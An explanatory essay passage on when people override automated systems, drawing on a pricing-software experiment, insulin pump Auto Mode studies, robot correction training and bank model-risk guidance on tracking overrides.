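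Suppose firms A and B both take the advice, and A undercuts B in round 2. The table shows A's price first, then B's.

| Round | Both follow the advice from round 3 | A overrides the advice in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

A might raise its price in round 3 because charging 1 looks foolish, or to show that it wants to end the price war. But the override extends the war by one round, which costs A 120 and B 60.

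Participants made this kind of override often. When the software recommended a price of 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time, depending on the game. They also rejected between 21% and 50% of its recommendations to charge 4. If people had followed the advice with only occasional mistakes, a price war would have lasted about one round. Wars actually lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and 3.1 rounds when only one firm used the software. The longest lasted 21 rounds.

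Two firms that always followed the advice would have earned 120 each per round. Pairs who both took the advice and could override it earned 68.66, or 43% less. In the last game, the average market price was 2.2 in the group that could override the software and 3.1 in the group that had no software at all. (This was good for the customers, since the software was helping the firms to collude.)

The experiment therefore supports the claim that needless overrides can make results worse, at least for the person making them. It gives much less support to the claim that people blame the system. Use of the software fell by about two percentage points per game among people who could override it, and by about five points among those who couldn't. If the first group had blamed the software for the results of their own overrides, they would, if anything, have given up on it faster.

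People who handed over all their pricing had a different reason to stop doing so. When only one firm used the software, the human opponent repeatedly undercut it in 44 of 127 games. The software's user earned about 21 per round in those games and 90 in the others. The undercutting wasn't profitable for the opponents either, and Normann and colleagues think these opponents simply wanted to beat the other firm.

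Use of the software is a rough measure of confidence, though. Participants lost nothing by receiving advice they could ignore, so they may have kept the software without thinking much of it. Normann and colleagues suggest that participants accepted the software in general but rejected particular recommendations, especially those that looked costly to follow.

### An insulin pump that kept handing back control

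People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, and the right dose keeps changing. The MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in 2016, was the first commercial pump to adjust background insulin automatically, using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body. Users still had to enter their carbohydrates and blood glucose for mealtime doses. When the pump's Auto Mode stopped, the pump returned to manual mode and the user had to take over.

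Among 58 people who had used the pump for three months, it left Auto Mode about four times a week. Of the exits with a known cause, 39% came from sensor problems and 23% from high blood glucose, while users switched Auto Mode off themselves in only 16%. Most exits were therefore not overrides, because the user did not choose to stop the automation.

In two studies, about a third of users stopped using the automation within a year. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2019) reports on 92 children and young adults at a diabetes centre in Colorado. Ten stopped using Auto Mode in the first three months and another 18 in the next three, or 30% in total. Average time in Auto Mode fell from 65.5% in the first month to 51.2% at six months. In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (2019), Lal, Basina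 and colleagues followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. After a year, 26 of them (33%) had stopped using Auto Mode.

The reasons people gave suggest that this decline, though it resembles the one the argument predicts, had a different cause. Sixteen of those 26 named problems with the sensor, and three named difficulty getting supplies. Another three feared low blood glucose, the reason closest to distrust of the pump's dosing. Two preferred injections, and two stopped because of sports. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experience, lists sensor error alerts, calibration work, finger-prick tests and too many alarms as the main complaints. In the Colorado group, 21 of the 28 who stopped using Auto Mode also stopped wearing the sensor.

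Most of these users seem to have given up because the automation was too much work, though distrust of the sensor may have contributed. Schoelwer, DeBoer and Breton point out in *Use of diabetes technology in children* (2024) that sensor readings don't always match a finger-prick test, which can make users distrust the technology if nobody has told them what to expect.

Later pumps kept more of their users.

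| Pump | People | Stopped using it | Time automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G, Colorado | 92 | 30% by 6 months (Auto Mode) | 51% at 6 months |
| MiniMed 670G, Lal and colleagues | 79 | 33% at 12 months (Auto Mode) | Not given |
| Control-IQ, Colorado | 191 | 4% at 6 months | At least 86% |
| Omnipod 5 | About 100 | About 9% by 12 months | Not given |
| MiniMed 780G | 4,120 | Not given | 94% |

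The Control-IQ figures come from the same Colorado centre, as reported in Healio's *More youths with type 1 diabetes meet time-in-range goal* (2021). *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* reports that nine people stopped using the Omnipod 5 within a year, out of a group of about 100, judging by its accident rates. One stopped because of pregnancy and another because of a move abroad.

According to *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology*, some of whose authors work for its maker, Control-IQ stops automating only when it loses the sensor's signal for 20 minutes or more. Automation resumes without any action by the user when valid readings return. With the 670G, by contrast, an exit from automation meant more work for the user.

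*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports that the 780G, the successor to the 670G, had 0.9 exits from automation a week, of which users started 0.5 and the pump 0.4. The figures for the 670G also work out at about 0.5 user-started exits a week, but that pump started roughly three more itself. *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents* reports that retention improved with the 780G. People therefore seem to have given up the 670G because it kept handing back control, not because they kept overriding it.

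None of these comparisons is randomised. The Colorado group that used Control-IQ started with better glucose control and had different sensors and training. Still, a fall from 30% to 4% at the same centre is large, and Schoelwer and colleagues describe the same pattern across several pumps.

### People may keep a system because they can override it

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. According to Normann and colleagues, participants in that study often adjusted the forecasts and made them less accurate, but they also used the algorithm more. Likewise, in the pricing experiment, an average of 82% of participants took the software when they could override it, compared with 53% when they had to hand over all decisions.

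A designer can compare the two effects. Suppose a system is worth 100 to each person who uses it without overriding it, and nothing to those who refuse it. If 53% accept a version that they can't override, its average value is 53. If 82% accept a version that they can override, that version is better as long as overrides waste less than about 35% of its value. In the pricing experiment they wasted all of it, because pairs who both took the advice earned slightly less than pairs who both declined it. (Few pairs declined, so that comparison is uncertain.)

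At the companies that Fildes and colleagues studied, large adjustments to sales forecasts tended to help and small ones often did harm. People seem satisfied with a little control, so a cap on the size of adjustments might keep them using the software, but it might also prevent the corrections worth making. Asking for a reason before a large adjustment would be better, because a planner who knows about a coming promotion can easily give one.

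### When losing confidence is correct

Confidence in a poor system should fall, as with the simulated hospital robot that was a worse choice than steering by hand. The word "erode" can mislead in such cases because it suggests the loss of something valuable.

Some of the decline in the pricing experiment was reasonable too. In the first game, 59% of the people who handed their pricing to the software and faced a human opponent earned less than the average pair of humans. They had reason to drop the software after seeing it do poorly against a human, even though it would have done very well against another copy of itself.

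The insulin pump is a harder case. In both studies of the 670G, people who spent more time in Auto Mode had better average glucose levels, so those who gave it up may have lost a benefit. However, the people who managed their diabetes best may also have found Auto Mode easier to keep on. The pump also sounds alarms at night and requires finger-prick tests, and glucose readings don't measure those burdens. Someone can believe that the pump doses insulin well and still sensibly decide that it isn't worth the trouble.

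### Learning from corrections

The argument also depends on the assumption that the system stays the same however often people override it. If engineers use the overrides to improve it, a period of frequent overrides may lead to fewer later on. A common method in robotics is to record what the robot sensed and what the operator did instead, then train the robot to do the same in similar situations. These corrections are useful because they come from situations the robot's own actions lead to. A skilled operator who demonstrates the task from the start may never show how to recover from a bad position.

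Overrides can also help engineers test a system, as when Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier partly on actions that employees had refused.

But needless overrides make poor training data. Suppose the delivery robot's operator overrides it on each of the 100 difficult deliveries, choosing a route that takes five minutes longer. If engineers train the robot to copy all 100 corrections, it will avoid 20 failures but make all 100 deliveries five minutes later, 80 of them needlessly. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a failure is worth more than 25 minutes of delay.

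Either way, the operator will have little left to correct, so overrides will fall sharply. A falling override rate doesn't prove that training has improved the robot, because the robot may just have learned to be as cautious as its operator. If engineers could identify the 20 necessary corrections and train on those alone, they would get the benefit without the needless delays.

Operators also need to know that the system has changed. An operator who learned to distrust the old version may keep overriding the new one, and those overrides will hide the improvement. Demonstrating the new version on cases where the old one failed would probably help more than announcing the change.

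### Finding out which overrides were necessary

An organisation can't tell justified distrust from needless overriding unless it estimates what the system would have done. It helps to record what the system was about to do, what the operator did instead and why. Engineers can then rerun the system's software in a simulator from the moment of the override. This works well for a pricing program with a known rule but is less reliable for a robot in a busy corridor, because simulated people may not move as real people would have.

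A second operator can also review the recording and judge whether the override was necessary. The reviewer should see only what happened before the takeover, since the safe ending may make the override look wise. A random sample is enough for a rough estimate. If the reviewer judges 20 of 25 sampled overrides needless, the true share is probably between about 60% and 90%.

The most direct method is to let the system continue in some of the cases that operators want to override. A car parts retailer did something similar when it followed its software in a random 15% of stores. The hospital robot might continue in one in ten cases where the operator asks to take over. About ten deliveries a month would then go ahead, and about two would fail.

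After three months, the hospital might have 24 successes in 30 attempts. If only half of the overrides were needless, a result at least this good would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests. The six failures would be acceptable if they only delayed bed linen, but not if the robot might knock over a patient. The emergency stop must always work, so the hospital should run the test only in corridors without patients and for loads that can wait. The hospital will then learn little about the dangerous cases, which it can test safely only in simulation.

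Operators should see the results, because an operator who never learns how the overridden deliveries would have ended has no reason to change.

### Override rates and bank guidance

Banks have the same problem when staff override the models that score loans or estimate losses. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, US regulators advised banks to examine the reasons for overrides and track their results. They treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revision.

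On 17 April 2026, three regulators replaced that guidance: the Federal Reserve, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits. The new guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. The FDIC says that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). A large bank that tracks overrides today therefore does so mainly because the records are useful.

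The new guidance also leaves out the systems that change fastest. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A separate framework for bank examiners from OCC (2026) covers agents and has sections on human-in-the-loop controls and performance monitoring.

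The 2011 advice to examine how overrides turned out, as well as how often they happened, was sound. The two groups of bail judges had similar override rates but opposite effects on misconduct. A change in the override rate means little without counts of the necessary overrides and of the failures nobody prevented.

| What the records show | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| More overrides, and at least as large a share of them necessary | The system has got worse or conditions have become harder | Repair the system or limit where it works |
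| More overrides, and a smaller share of them necessary | Operators have lost confidence without good reason, or have been told to be more careful | Show operators what the system would have done |
| Fewer overrides, and no more failures | The system has improved, or operators have stopped overriding it needlessly | Carry on, but check for excessive caution |
| Fewer overrides, and more failures | Operators have stopped watching closely | Reduce their workload and test their attention |

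In the hospital example, overrides doubled while the share that prevented a failure fell from 20% to 12%, which matches the second row. If the hospital had looked only at the override count, it might have concluded that the robot was getting worse and paid for a repair it didn't need.
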